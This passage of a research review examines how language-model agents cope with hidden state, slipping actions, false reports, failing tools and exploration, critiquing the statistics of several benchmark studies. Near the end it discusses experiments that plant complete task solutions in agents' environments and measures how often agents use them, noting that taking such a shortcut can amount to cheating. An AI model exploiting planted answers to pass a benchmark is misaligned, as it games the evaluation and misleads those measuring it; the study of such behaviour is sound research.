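GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B always reached the goal, but usually not by the shortest route. Most of the other models did poorly, and a second task, uncovering the whole map, showed why. The weaker models tended to move up and to the right whatever the map looked like. In corners with walls above and to the right, they often repeated the same few moves for tens of steps, sometimes more than a hundred. Without examples, Llama-3.3-70B uncovered only 16% of the Medium map, while an agent that moved at random uncovered 46% because it eventually wandered out of any corner.

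The loops may have lasted longer because each model received only the last two maps. In a corner with nothing new to reveal, its input was almost the same on every lap, and so were the probabilities of its next moves. If a model has a 95% chance of repeating a loop after each lap, it makes 20 laps on average before it leaves. However, giving the models a longer record had made the looping worse.

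After seeing examples, GPT-5-mini uncovered the entire Medium map in the exploration task, yet it never reached the goal on the same map. That layout has several dead-end bays beside the main route. An agent given the goal's location may keep heading straight for it and end up in a bay, while an agent tasked only with uncovering new cells has no reason to keep heading in one direction. This explanation is a guess, but the difference between the two results is a reason not to use the success rate in reaching a goal as a measure of exploration.

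The models never played with the whole map in view, so the study cannot show how much of the looping is due to hidden state. The preference for certain directions might appear on a visible map too. Arghal and colleagues mirrored and rotated their visible grids and found no significant change in GPT-OSS-20B's performance, which is evidence against a strong preference in that model but little evidence about the weaker models in the other study. Rotating the 5 × 5-view maps would be a simple test. If the agents then got stuck in a different corner of the layout, again with walls above and to the right, the cause would be their preference and not the layout.

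The detours are also hard to judge. The shortest routes, which take 24 to 26 steps, are based on knowledge of the whole map, so even an excellent explorer cannot always match them. On the Hard map, for example, going straight up from the start looks best through a 5 × 5 window but is a longer way round. GPT-5's 44 steps on the Medium map include both avoidable and unavoidable detours. Coin Collector had a script that explored without the map, and a similar script here would have provided a fairer standard. Sandfuchs and colleagues left such programs out because they wanted to compare models only with random moves and with perfect knowledge.

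Each result with examples comes from only 13 attempts. An agent with the random mover's 8% chance of success would fail all 13 about a third of the time, so a score of 0% does not show that a model was worse than chance at reaching the goal. Strong results are more reliable, since an agent that succeeds in all 13 attempts is very unlikely to have a true success rate below 75%.

### Switching the need for memory on and off

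Both maze studies used a map that persisted, so neither tests how well a model remembers a layout. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game does test this, but it also has noise and hazards, so comparing its scores with those from the mazes would not isolate the effect of memory.

A designer could isolate it by running each maze in three versions with the same goal and step limit:

| Version | What the agent sees | What it has to do |
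|---|---|---|
| Open | The whole map | Plan a route |
| Fog with a lasting map | Every cell seen so far | Plan and explore |
| Fog without a map | The current window and a record of past windows | Plan, explore and remember |

The drop in score from the first version to the second measures the effect of hiding the layout, and the drop from the second to the third measures the effect of having to remember it. An agent with perfect memory would score the same in both foggy versions, because it could draw the lasting map itself from the record, so an exploring script can serve as the reference policy for both. Its score also shows how much of the first drop would remain even for a good explorer.

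The second drop would still combine two problems, since a model may lose track of earlier windows or fail to fit them together into a map. Asking it to write down the map after every move would help separate the two problems. If the written map is right but the next move is still poor, the model's difficulty is in planning or exploring.

Such a comparison would be most useful with stronger models. The visible and hidden versions of PARTNR were tested with only two Llama models from 2024, and the Coin Collector study used small or fast models. The best models of late 2026 may lose much less performance when part of a task is hidden, or they may take longer but still finish tasks that weaker models fail.

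## How agents behave when actions fail and signals are noisy

Researchers can measure the effect of slips the same way as the effect of hidden state, by running two versions of a task that differ only in whether actions can fail. This is easy in Frozen Lake, which has a setting that turns slips off.

### The same lake with and without slips

In *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein (2025) had Qwen2.5 models cross randomly generated frozen lakes on a 4 × 4 grid, each with a safe path to the goal. On firm ice, every move works, while on slippery ice, two moves in three go sideways. Models earn 1 point for reaching the goal and lose half a point for each invalid command. They also trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model by trial and error on firm ice only.

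| Agent | Average score, firm ice | Average score, slippery ice |
|---|---|---|
| 72 billion parameters, no extra training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| 3 billion parameters, no extra training | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 billion parameters, trained on firm ice | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Slips reduced the large model's score by three quarters and the trained small model's by 60%. They would lower even a perfect player's score. On the standard 4 × 4 map, the best possible policy reaches the goal about 82% of the time, according to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026). The best possible score differs on the random maps, but unavoidable bad luck is unlikely to explain the large model's fall from 0.38 to 0.09.

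After the small model trained on firm ice, its score on slippery ice rose from 0.04 to 0.23, so some of what it learned carried over. The gain is limited, probably because slips change which moves are best.

Before training, the small model did better on slippery ice than on firm ice. Each prompt described only the current position, and the model ran at temperature 0. If such an agent walks into a wall on firm ice, it gets the same prompt again and normally repeats its choice until the episode ends. A slip can move it to another square, where it may choose better. Slips also drop the agent into holes sooner, which leaves it less time to lose points for invalid commands, so the higher score may not mean it reached the goal more often.

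When newer models know the odds that an action will fail, they can plan for it. In the earlier study by Gross and colleagues, open models that chose one move at a time generally did worse than conventionally trained game-playing networks. In the later study, Gross gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro a formal description of each game and had them write the parameters of a small neural network that would choose the moves. In all 18 runs, across three games, the resulting policy reached the best possible probability of success. The games were fully visible and the odds were given, so the models did not have to discover that actions can fail or notice when one had failed.

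### Treating the likeliest outcome as certain

Some planning methods go wrong because they ignore less likely results. *PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two stocks. Stock A always earns 0.9, while stock B earns 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. RAP, a method in which a language model predicts the results of its actions and searches among them, keeps only the most frequent result of each action. It therefore values B at 1 and chooses it over A, although B earns only 0.6 on average. The paper's own method, also called PlanU, keeps a range of possible results for each action and chooses A.

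They also made actions unreliable in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. Each action had a 20% chance of failing and leaving the blocks where they were. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B with three methods. In the chain-of-thought method, the model reasons step by step. The second column shows how often a perfect plan would succeed if nobody checked whether each action had worked, which is 0.8ⁿ for n steps.

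| Fewest steps needed | Perfect plan, unchecked | Chain of thought | RAP | PlanU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 35% | 95% | 100% |
| 4 | 41% | 24% | 55% | 84% |
| 6 | 26% | 12% | 26% | 52% |
| 8 | 17% | 1% | 18% | 24% |

Chain of thought did worse than a perfect plan carried out without checks at every task length, and RAP did about as well as such a plan on the longer tasks. PlanU did better throughout, but it tries actions in the real game while it searches, so it benefits from practice as well as from handling chance better. Even PlanU solved only a quarter of the eight-step tasks with this small model.

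### WildGrid

In these puzzles, slips are the only complication. WildGrid, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's grid game with the 5 × 5 window and the rule tiles, combines slips with hidden state, noisy observations and changing rules. The agent must collect three keys and open a door within a step limit, such as 200.

Besides moving, the agent can INTERACT with the tile in front of it, which may be a rule tile, a hazard or the door. It can also SCAN to widen its view or MEASURE to reveal hidden cells. All three actions use energy, which the agent can restore by stepping on an energy tile.

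The game also changes as it goes on. Every 25 steps, the "weather" can change how reliable actions are and how fast energy drains. Every 50 steps, a teleport can move the agent to a fixed landmark. Every 100 steps, the agent's abilities drift, so moves may slip more often or sensing may use more energy.

Slips themselves should do little harm. Each game's basic slip rate is between 0 and 0.1, and the agent can see from the record of recent events when a move has slipped. At the average rate of 0.05, an agent that repeats failed moves needs about one extra move for every twenty.

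Pezeshkpour and Hruschka ran 50 games for each model and grid size with all the difficulties active. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average number of steps in won games.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% (35) | 40% (51) | 26% (85) |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% (23) | 22% (32) | 30% (42) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% (43) | 28% (37) | 38% (73) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% (31) | 42% (55) | 32% (53) |
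| Qwen3-235B | 2% (110) | 0% | 0% |

Without Qwen3, the average success rate falls from 45% on the smallest grid to 33% and 32% on the two larger ones. The ranking also changes: Gemini 3 Pro leads on the smallest and largest grids, and Gemini 3 Flash leads on the middle one. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka infer that different strategies suit different conditions. But with 50 games, the standard error of each rate is about 7 points, and on the two smaller grids the leader won only one more game than the runner-up. The data are sufficient to conclude that Qwen3 is much weaker than the others, but not to rank the other four reliably.

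Judging by the step counts, a typical win on the 6 × 6 grid came before the first teleport, and the four stronger models won, on average, before the first drift at step 100, even on the largest grid. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well agents adapt to drift. Drift may have prevented some late wins, but many of those games would already have been going badly.

It is also unclear how many of the games a perfect player would win, because getting the third key takes some luck with the rule tiles or hidden cells. Running a reference policy with the rules built in would show how much of the failure was bad luck.

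### Sensing early

GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini and the two Gemini models used SCAN and MEASURE mostly in the first few steps, then mainly moved. GPT-5 mini sensed the most. Qwen3 hardly sensed and spent its early steps, and most of its energy, interacting with tiles.

Sensing early makes sense because the agent can use the information for longer. But information in WildGrid goes out of date, so a good agent might also scan after a teleport or a change in the weather. The decline in sensing could mean that the agents treated their information as sufficient, were saving energy, or had no energy left. Comparing sensing just before and after each teleport or weather change would help distinguish these explanations.

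GPT-5 mini also won in the fewest steps on every grid size. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that it had partly inferred an unstated goal of being efficient. The prompt did hint at this goal by telling the agents that actions have costs and that finishing was not their only job. The averages also include only won games, so an agent that wins mainly the easy games will have a low step count even if it isn't especially efficient. GPT-5 mini won fewer games than the other three on the two smaller grids.

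### When noise and teleports seem to help

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested each difficulty separately, varying its strength with the others switched off. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro won more often with moderate observation noise than with none, and GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when teleports came every 10 steps. Gemini 3 Pro also did better with a moderate share of hidden cells, and GPT-5 mini with the largest share. Faster-spreading hazards, however, generally lowered success.

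Each of these points rests on only five games per model, so its standard error can reach about 22 points. If noise had no effect and an agent had a 50% chance of winning each game at each of five noise levels, the gap between its best and worst measured win rates would still average about 50 points. Even five wins out of five are compatible with a true success rate of 55%. With four models and four difficulties, some curves would be likely to rise in the middle by chance.

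Even if some of the improvements are real, they may not show that uncertainty is good for agents. A teleport disrupts the agent's plan, but it can also move the agent out of a corner where it was stuck. A hidden cell can turn into a key, so more hidden cells may mean more chances to find the third key. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest instead that a larger share of hidden cells prompts agents to probe more systematically. GPT-5 mini used MEASURE more as the share rose, from 0 times to an average of 2.6, but it would have to do this under either explanation.

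The statistical analysis is inconclusive. It combined the games from all the tests and used nine features, including the noise rate and the share of hidden cells, to predict wins. The predictions were right about 60% of the time, but always predicting a loss would have been right 63.5% of the time in the main test alone, so the features explain little.

### A lockbox with false reports

*Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) provides much better evidence that noise can raise a score. It tests an agent on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle in which some moving parts block others. This lockbox has four moving parts, called joints, each with two positions. The agent has 20 steps to move a particular joint, and it has to work out which joints block which from its successful and failed attempts.

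In a simulated version, the researchers had GPT-4o choose the joints and inverted the reported outcome of each action with a fixed probability. If a joint had moved, for example, the agent might read that it had not. The box worked normally. They tried seven probabilities from 0 to 60%, with 30 trials at each.

GPT-4o solved the box in 7 of 30 trials (23.3%) when all reports were true. When 40% of the reports were inverted, its success rate was about 2.85 times as high, or about 20 of 30. Success declined again at higher inversion rates. The gap of about 43 points between true reports and 40% inversion is 3.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even after allowing for 40% being the best of six noise levels. The size of the effect is much less certain, with a 95% interval for the ratio of about 1.4 to 5.7.

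Zenkri and Brock's explanation is that false reports break repetitive loops. If a joint doesn't move, the state stays the same, and the agent has no new information to prompt a different choice. A false report changes the agent's input and may lead it to try something else. They counted a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions appeared at least twice in a trial. With true reports, about 80% of trials had a loop, and this figure was about 26% lower with 40% noise. Conditions with more loops also had lower success rates, with a correlation of −0.69.

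This evidence is limited because failed trials are longer. A trial ends when the agent solves the box, while a failed trial always runs for 20 steps, which gives the agent more chances to repeat a sequence. An agent that picked among four joints at random would repeat a sequence of three in about three quarters of 20-step trials, but in fewer than one in ten 8-step trials. Avoiding loops may help an agent succeed, but successful trials could also contain fewer loops because they end sooner. Counting loops only in the first eight steps of every trial would be a fairer comparison.

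The explanation is still plausible, because a single report with a 40% chance of error removes only about 3% of the uncertainty about which of two equally likely outcomes occurred. GPT-4o did best when it could learn almost nothing from a single report, which suggests that it benefited from varying its actions more rather than from understanding the box better. Zenkri and Brock also caution against interpreting the higher score as better reasoning. They compared their agents with a strategy modelled on human problem-solving, but an agent that chooses at random would be a more useful comparison here. If random choices also solved the box two thirds of the time, the noise might simply have made GPT-4o behave more randomly.

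An agent that makes the best use of true reports cannot gain from false ones, because it could invert some of the reports itself if that helped. So if an agent does better with observation noise, it was not making the best use of true reports. This argument does not apply to teleports, because they change what the agent can reach.

Zenkri and Brock began the study because of a similar pattern in a real robot controlled by OpenAI's o1. The model solved the box in 8 of 10 trials whether it received photographs, photographs with depth information or an exact description of the joints. It reached that level after 11 steps with photographs and 15 with exact descriptions, even though it misread the results of its actions more often with photographs (22% against 5%). Ten trials per condition are too few to show that the difference in speed is real. The human-inspired strategy, which also received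 exact descriptions, solved 80% of trials within 9 steps and eventually solved them all.

### Tools that reject calls

For agents that use software tools, the most common test is a tool call that fails. *AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) has agents fill gaps in plans such as course timetables. Some candidates for a gap are misleading because they satisfy the gap's own rules but break a rule for the whole plan. In one experiment, each tool call failed with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a mid-sized open model, did noticeably worse at 0.1 and worse still at 0.3, especially on tasks with many gaps and many misleading candidates.

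The step limit probably does not explain most of this. Without injected failures, the model took an average of 156 steps per task across all types of plan, and the limit was 600. Even if every step were a tool call, retrying at a failure rate of 0.3 would raise the average only to about 223. But the benchmark can also limit how many questions an agent may ask about a gap. If rejected questions count towards that limit, the agent cannot recover the lost information by retrying. The experiment used one model, one type of plan and one seed. The course set has 54 tasks, one for each combination of gaps and misleading candidates, so the result for each combination depends on one task.

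*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares tool failures with other disturbances. It takes 199 short tasks from five benchmarks and alters them in 22 ways, grouped by the part of the POMDP that each disturbs. The table shows how far the success rates of three of the 21 models fell, in percentage points. Without disturbances, ToolRL-3B, a small model trained to use tools, solved 64% of the tasks, Qwen3-32B 75% and OpenAI's o4-mini 71%.

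| Group | Example | ToolRL-3B | Qwen3-32B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors in the user's request | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Action | A second tool with the same name | 14 | 10 | 16 |
| Reward | Misleading hints about a tool's price or speed | 45 | 37 | 33 |
| Transition | An error message after the first call | 32 | 38 | 28 |

The observation changes did little harm because a request with a typo is still easy to understand. Inverting a report is different because it replaces a true statement with a false one. The "reward" group is closer to misleading information than to a change in reward, since what counts as a correct answer stays the same. Models often chose a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even when its description gave a higher price.

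The loss after an error message is striking because the error is visible and happens only once, so an agent that had made the right call could recover by repeating it exactly. ToolRL-3B failed 808 of the 1,194 trials with such errors. Its failure rate on undisturbed tasks would account for about 430 of those failures. In 47% of the 808 failures, the model made no second call and often told the user to try again later. In the other 53%, it made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly different arguments.

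Some of these wrong calls may have been reasonable. One of the six error messages was that a parameter was no longer valid, and changing the parameter is a sensible response to that. A grader that checks for the original call rewards agents that ignore the message, as in Kraishan's experiment with a parameter that was renamed for a single call. Similarly, when access is refused, many people would want an agent to report the refusal rather than keep trying.

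Larger models did not recover from errors better. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B both solved about 38% of tasks after an error, although the larger model solved 8 percentage points more when no error occurred. The training method made more difference. A version of the 3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate error-free examples solved 60% of tasks without errors but only 2% after an error, while ToolRL-3B, trained with reinforcement learning, fell from 64% to 32%.

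### Training with noise

Training agents in imperfect environments might help if they fail because they have never encountered an error. Zhou and colleagues retrained the small model on tasks with altered requests, tools and descriptions, but without any error messages. Its success rate after error messages still rose from 32% to 41%, closing about 27% of the gap to its performance on undisturbed tasks. The training apparently made the model more persistent, as the number of trials in which it gave up without a second call fell from about 380 to 240, while wrong calls increased slightly.

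Training therefore carried over only partly to a new kind of disturbance. In a further test, agents trained on altered requests and duplicate tools were then tested on misleading hints about price and speed. Their success rate rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. Training that included such hints raised it to 30.3%, so training without them produced a little over a third of that gain. Performance on undisturbed tasks stayed the same.

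Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, report gains on clean tasks as well. Their method, NoisyAgent, trains agents with users who are vague, inconsistent or rambling, and with tools that fail or return incomplete or misleading results. Training starts without noise and adds more once the agent does nearly as well with noise as without it. At least half of the practice attempts stay clean throughout. The table averages success rates over six types of customer-service and consumer tasks, with four attempts at each task. The training without noise used GSPO, the learning method NoisyAgent builds on.

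| Model and training | Clean tasks | Noisy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained without noise | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 28.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained without noise | 35.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7% | 32.1% |

Training with noise raised scores by about 4 to 5 points on noisy tasks and 1 to 2 points on clean ones. Both models improved on clean tasks of all six types, but these twelve comparisons come from only two trained agents, so they are not independent. A second training run could easily differ by a point or two.

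The results on noisy tasks do not show that the skill extends to new kinds of noise. Several of the same researchers built the noisy test, which also disturbs users and tools, so although the tasks were new to NoisyAgent, the kinds of noise were probably familiar. The partial transfer reported by Zhou and colleagues is better evidence of how agents handle new kinds of noise.

Any benefit from noise in training depends on mixing it with clean practice. When Chen and colleagues put noise into every practice attempt, Qwen3-8B solved 14.8% of clean food-delivery tasks and 13.3% of noisy ones, hardly better than with no extra training (13.8% and 11.8%). Training without noise gave 21.3% and 16.0%, and NoisyAgent, which mixes noisy and clean practice, gave 22.3% and 21.5%.

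On retail tasks, noise roughly doubled the untrained model's tool calls, from 7.1 to 13.9 per episode. Training with NoisyAgent reduced this to 11.4, while training without noise left it at 13.7. The model trained with NoisyAgent seems to have wasted fewer calls, though it also wrote about twice as much text.

### Unnoticed failures and the case for noise

There is good evidence that unnoticed failures harm an agent that never checks its work. This follows from the arithmetic of multi-step plans, and runs of the Patrol script with and without checking confirm it on ALFWorld. It is less certain how much current language models lose this way, because Bench2Robust mixes visible and silent failures and most of the other experiments used small or older models.

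The evidence that noise helps agents in general is weaker. The clearest case is the lockbox, a single puzzle tested with one older model that tended to repeat itself. A three-way comparison with a current model would be more informative. One group of agents would get true reports, a second would get partly false ones, and a third would get true reports while a program replaced any action that had just failed in the same state with a random alternative. If the third group did at least as well as the second, breaking loops would be enough to explain the gain, and there would be no reason to give agents false information.

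## Measuring exploration from actions

An agent explores when it acts to get new information. An evaluator sees the action but not the reason for it. If an agent in a maze steps into a corridor it has never seen, it may be looking for new rooms, or it may have worked out that the corridor is a shortcut to a door it already knows.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue that behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent is curious. They imagine two agents studying a new material. One tests its hypotheses in arbitrary order, while the other predicts what each experiment would show and runs the one it expects to learn most from. Both might run the same experiments for a while, but only the second is curious in their sense. They add that today's language models explore only by chance, because the models' weights do not change as they act. That goes too far,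 since Bayes' rule is also a fixed function, yet it updates beliefs in response to evidence. The paper leaves open whether a model could do the same within its context.

### A grid with an unknown task graph

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) count moves that, in their view, no reasonable strategy would include. They do not try to infer what the agent intended.

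Their agent walks around a grid and sees only its own cell and the directions open to it. Some cells hold tasks, one of which is the goal. The agent completes a task by standing on its cell once the task's prerequisites are done. Some tasks need all their prerequisites and others need any one of them. When the agent reaches a task, it learns which tasks come before and after it, but not where they are. If the prerequisites aren't done yet, it has to come back later. The tasks have random names such as D7UX, so a model cannot guess their order from general knowledge. The step limit is three times the number of open cells.

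A task is "pending" if the agent has found it and met its prerequisites. A cell is "unobserved" if the agent has visited a neighboring cell but has not entered the cell itself. Pending tasks and unobserved cells together determine whether the agent should explore or exploit, meaning act on what it already knows.

| Situation | Sensible targets | Move required |
|---|---|---|
| No task is pending | Unobserved cells | Explore |
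| The goal is pending | The goal | Exploit |
| Other tasks are pending and no unobserved cells remain | Pending tasks | Exploit |
| Other tasks are pending and unobserved cells remain | Both | Either |

In the last situation, the agent cannot know whether a detour through new cells will be worthwhile, so Park and colleagues accept either choice.

### When a move counts as an error

A progress event occurs when the agent completes a pending task or enters an unobserved cell. The program judges each move by four rules:

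1. A move that makes progress is never an error.
2. A move that brings the agent no closer to any target is an error.
3. If there is only one target, a move towards it is not an error.
4. If there are several targets, a move towards at least one of them is an error only if it raises the "stale score".

The fourth rule is needed because an agent between two targets could walk back and forth forever, getting closer to one of them with every step. The stale score measures repetition since the last progress event:

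S = c + e + n

c is the number of separate loops in the agent's path, which equals the number of different connections it has used, minus the number of different cells it has visited, plus 1. e counts crossings of each connection after the first two, and n counts visits to each cell after the first two. The first two crossings are not counted because an explorer may have to walk into a dead end and back out.

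An error counts as an exploration error if the agent had to explore and as an exploitation error if it had to exploit. If either was acceptable, the error counts as both. Each error rate is the number of errors of that type divided by the number of moves made in the relevant situations.

### A short path worked by hand

Suppose a corridor has five cells, A to E. The agent starts in B, finds a task in C that depends on another task, completes that one in D and returns to C to complete the first. This is progress, so the stale score starts again from zero. No task is pending now, and the targets are the unobserved cells A and E. The agent then dithers:

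| Move | c | e | n | S | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. C to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2. B to C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3. C to D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4. D to C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 5. C to B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 6. B to C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 7. C to D | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 | Yes |

Every move leads towards one end of the corridor, so only the stale score can reveal the errors. On its fourth move, the agent reaches C for the third time, counting its start there. On its fifth, it crosses the connection between B and C for the third time. The agent makes four exploration errors in seven moves, a rate of 57%.

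The example also shows two weaknesses of the metric. It doesn't count the pointless trip to B and back in the first two moves as an error, but it does count the seventh move as one, even if the agent has finally decided to go to E. After the sixth move, the agent is in C, two steps from either unobserved cell, and the first step toward either one counts as an error because the agent wavered earlier. The count is therefore useful for summarizing a long path but unreliable for judging a single move.

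### Exploration errors and success

Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. A straight-line fit to the logarithm of exploration error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rate between models (R² = 0.947). Exploitation error accounted for almost none of it (R² = 0.006).

Part of this contrast follows from the design of the task. An agent must find the tasks that lead to the goal in order to reach it, and if it finds few tasks, it has few chances to exploit them badly. As in the lockbox experiment, failed episodes also last longer, which leaves more time for repetition. Counting only the errors in the first 30 moves, for example, would make the comparison fairer.

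Exploration error is also less closely linked to success for individual models. In one comparison, GPT-4.1 had a higher exploration error than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (0.297 against 0.172) but solved 17 of 27 games, while Flash Lite solved 14. Park and colleagues warn against ranking agents by error rates alone, because each agent's path determines how often it has to explore.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every game and explored about equally often in the first half of an episode. After that, Gemini kept entering new cells on its way to known tasks, while Claude tended to stay on familiar cells even when a route through new ones was just as short. An agent that takes the familiar route misses a chance to gain information without taking extra steps, unless it already knows all it needs. The metric does not distinguish between the two routes, because both lead towards a target.

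A summary of the state helped two weaker models a great deal. At every step, a program listed the cells visited, the unobserved cells within reach, the tasks found and the tasks ready to complete.

| Model | Summary | Success rate | Exploration error | Exploitation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | No | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 |
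| GPT-4.1 | No | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 |

With 27 games per row, both gains in success are about three times their standard error. The agent could have derived everything in the summary from its history, so the models had been failing to keep track of what they had seen. But the summary also lists unobserved cells and ready tasks, which are the targets that the metric uses, so the program does part of the reasoning as well as storing observations.

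Of four prompts given to GPT-4.1, the one with a sentence telling it to prioritise unvisited cells produced the fewest exploration errors and the highest success rate.

### Slips would distort the count

This metric assumes that the agent's position shows what it chose to do, which isn't true if moves can slip. If a slip leaves the agent in place, the agent gets no closer to a target, so the second rule counts an error. With a slip rate of 10%, a flawless agent would have an error rate of about 10%, more than three times that of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with the summary. A slip that pushes the agent sideways can count as two errors, one for the slip and another if the agent passes through places it has already visited on the way back.

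A designer could judge each command by where it would have led without the slip. This works if slips only block moves. But on the frozen lake, the safest choice can be to aim at the edge of the map, which this method would count as an error. There the program would have to compare the expected results of each choice.

The metric counts repeated visits to a cell as waste, but these visits may be a good way to gather information when the view is noisy or hazards spread. An agent also has to repeat an action to learn how often it fails.

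### Exploration when rewards are random

Early studies of exploration in language models mostly used bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown average rewards. Researchers can measure exploration in these problems by regret, the reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best action. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a version in 2024 in which one of five actions gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6, and each of the other four does so with probability 0.4.

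An agent that tries each action once and then always chooses the one with the highest average reward so far can permanently abandon the best action. In 35% of runs, the best action gives no reward on its first try while at least one other action does, so its average stays at zero and the agent never chooses it again. Such an agent earns on average 0.2 less per round than it would with the best action, while choosing at random earns only 0.16 less. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore also recorded "suffix failures", runs in which the agent never chooses the best action again after a given round.

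Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, avoids this trap. The agent keeps a belief about the rewards, draws one plausible hypothesis from it, acts as if that hypothesis were true, and updates the belief with the result. An action that has done badly a few times still looks best in some draws, so the agent occasionally tries it again.

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, built a posterior-sampling agent from three language models. One keeps the agent's belief as text, one draws a hypothesis from it, and one chooses actions that suit the hypothesis. On the five-action problem, the agent had lower regret over 100 rounds than conventional posterior sampling, provided the model that draws hypotheses ran at a temperature of 1.2. At lower temperatures, that model too often drew the hypothesis that favoured the action that looked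 best so far. The comparison used only 20 runs, and Arumugam and Griffiths do not claim that their version is better in general.

These simple problems reveal little about current models. In the 2026 experiment with meaningless action names, without such help, two of three models did about as well as a standard algorithm.

### RiverSwim

Random transitions make exploration harder because the agent may need several lucky moves before it sees any benefit. In RiverSwim, the agent starts at the downstream end of a chain of states. Swimming downstream always works and earns 0.005 at the starting point. Swimming upstream works 35% of the time, and 5% of the time the current pushes the agent back. The reward at the upstream end is 1.

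Arumugam and Griffiths shortened the river from the usual six states to three and allowed six moves per episode. If the same odds hold throughout the river, an agent that always swims upstream arrives in time to collect the large reward in only about 55% of episodes. One failed episode is therefore weak evidence against swimming upstream. Reflexion, an agent that writes itself lessons after each episode, nevertheless stopped swimming upstream after failed attempts and took the small reward instead.

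The posterior-sampling agent also learned little with GPT-4o, though it did about as well as the conventional algorithm with o1-mini, a stronger model at the time. But when the researchers added a fourth state and allowed 20 moves, the agent's regret grew at a steady rate, which means it had stopped improving.

By the same calculation, an agent that keeps swimming upstream in the longer river has about a 95% chance of arriving in time, so bad luck does not explain this result. The written belief, however, grew from 18 transition probabilities to 32. It kept giving weight to transitions that did not exist, and the acting model often chose poor actions even when the sampled hypothesis was accurate, so wrong beliefs and wrong actions both contributed.

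Arumugam and Griffiths expected stronger models to overcome these problems. Gross's 2026 experiment with slippery games supports that expectation for planning, but it gave the models the odds, so it did not test whether they could learn the odds by exploring.

Posterior sampling can also skip useful information-gathering actions in a benchmark, because it takes only actions that would be best under some hypothesis. In the house with the key, it would sample one room as the key's location and open that door without ever looking through the glass. Arumugam and Griffiths showed this with a bandit in which one action never gives the highest reward but reveals which action does. Their posterior-sampling agent did not take that action. A second agent, which weighed the expected loss from each action against the information gained, took the revealing action first and the best action from then on.

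### Discoveries that agents ignore

Finding information helps an agent only if the agent uses it. Engländer and colleagues measured finding and use separately by recording how often agents came across a planted solution and how often they opened or ran it. The table shows the range across three models.

| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent found the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
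|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | over 90% | under 7% |

According to the documentation in AppWorld, one command "returns the complete solution to this task". This text appeared in 97.5% of runs with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, and the model used the command in 0.5% of runs.

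Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of discovered solutions it used on Terminal-Bench from 18% to 46%. Adding an editing tool on SWE-Bench raised the success rate but made agents less likely to use a solution they had found, perhaps because they went straight to editing.

Engländer and colleagues call the missing ability environmental curiosity. But an agent might also leave a file named "solution" alone because opening it looks like cheating, and a benchmark should not penalise that. Their experiment does not fully separate this explanation from a lack of curiosity. Planting a legitimate but unexpected fact, such as a note that a server has moved, would be a cleaner test. The three models in the experiment were also well behind the best models of late 2026.

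### Training that makes questions matter less

Training can weaken an agent's use of information even while its score improves. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on tasks that required asking questions, and rewarded only the final result. In MediQ, a medical task, the agent reads a short case description, questions a simulated patient and chooses a diagnosis. Zou and colleagues measured exploration by the number of new facts each question brought out. The reward rose during training, but this number did not.

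They then replaced all of the patient's answers with "Unknown".

| Agent | Accuracy with real answers | Accuracy with "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25% | 30.50% |
| After training | 61.00% | 55.50% |

Training raised accuracy by about 20 points with real answers and by 25 points without them, so the answers now made only half as much difference. The agent had apparently learned to get more out of the case description or to guess better. It also stuck to its first judgement more often.

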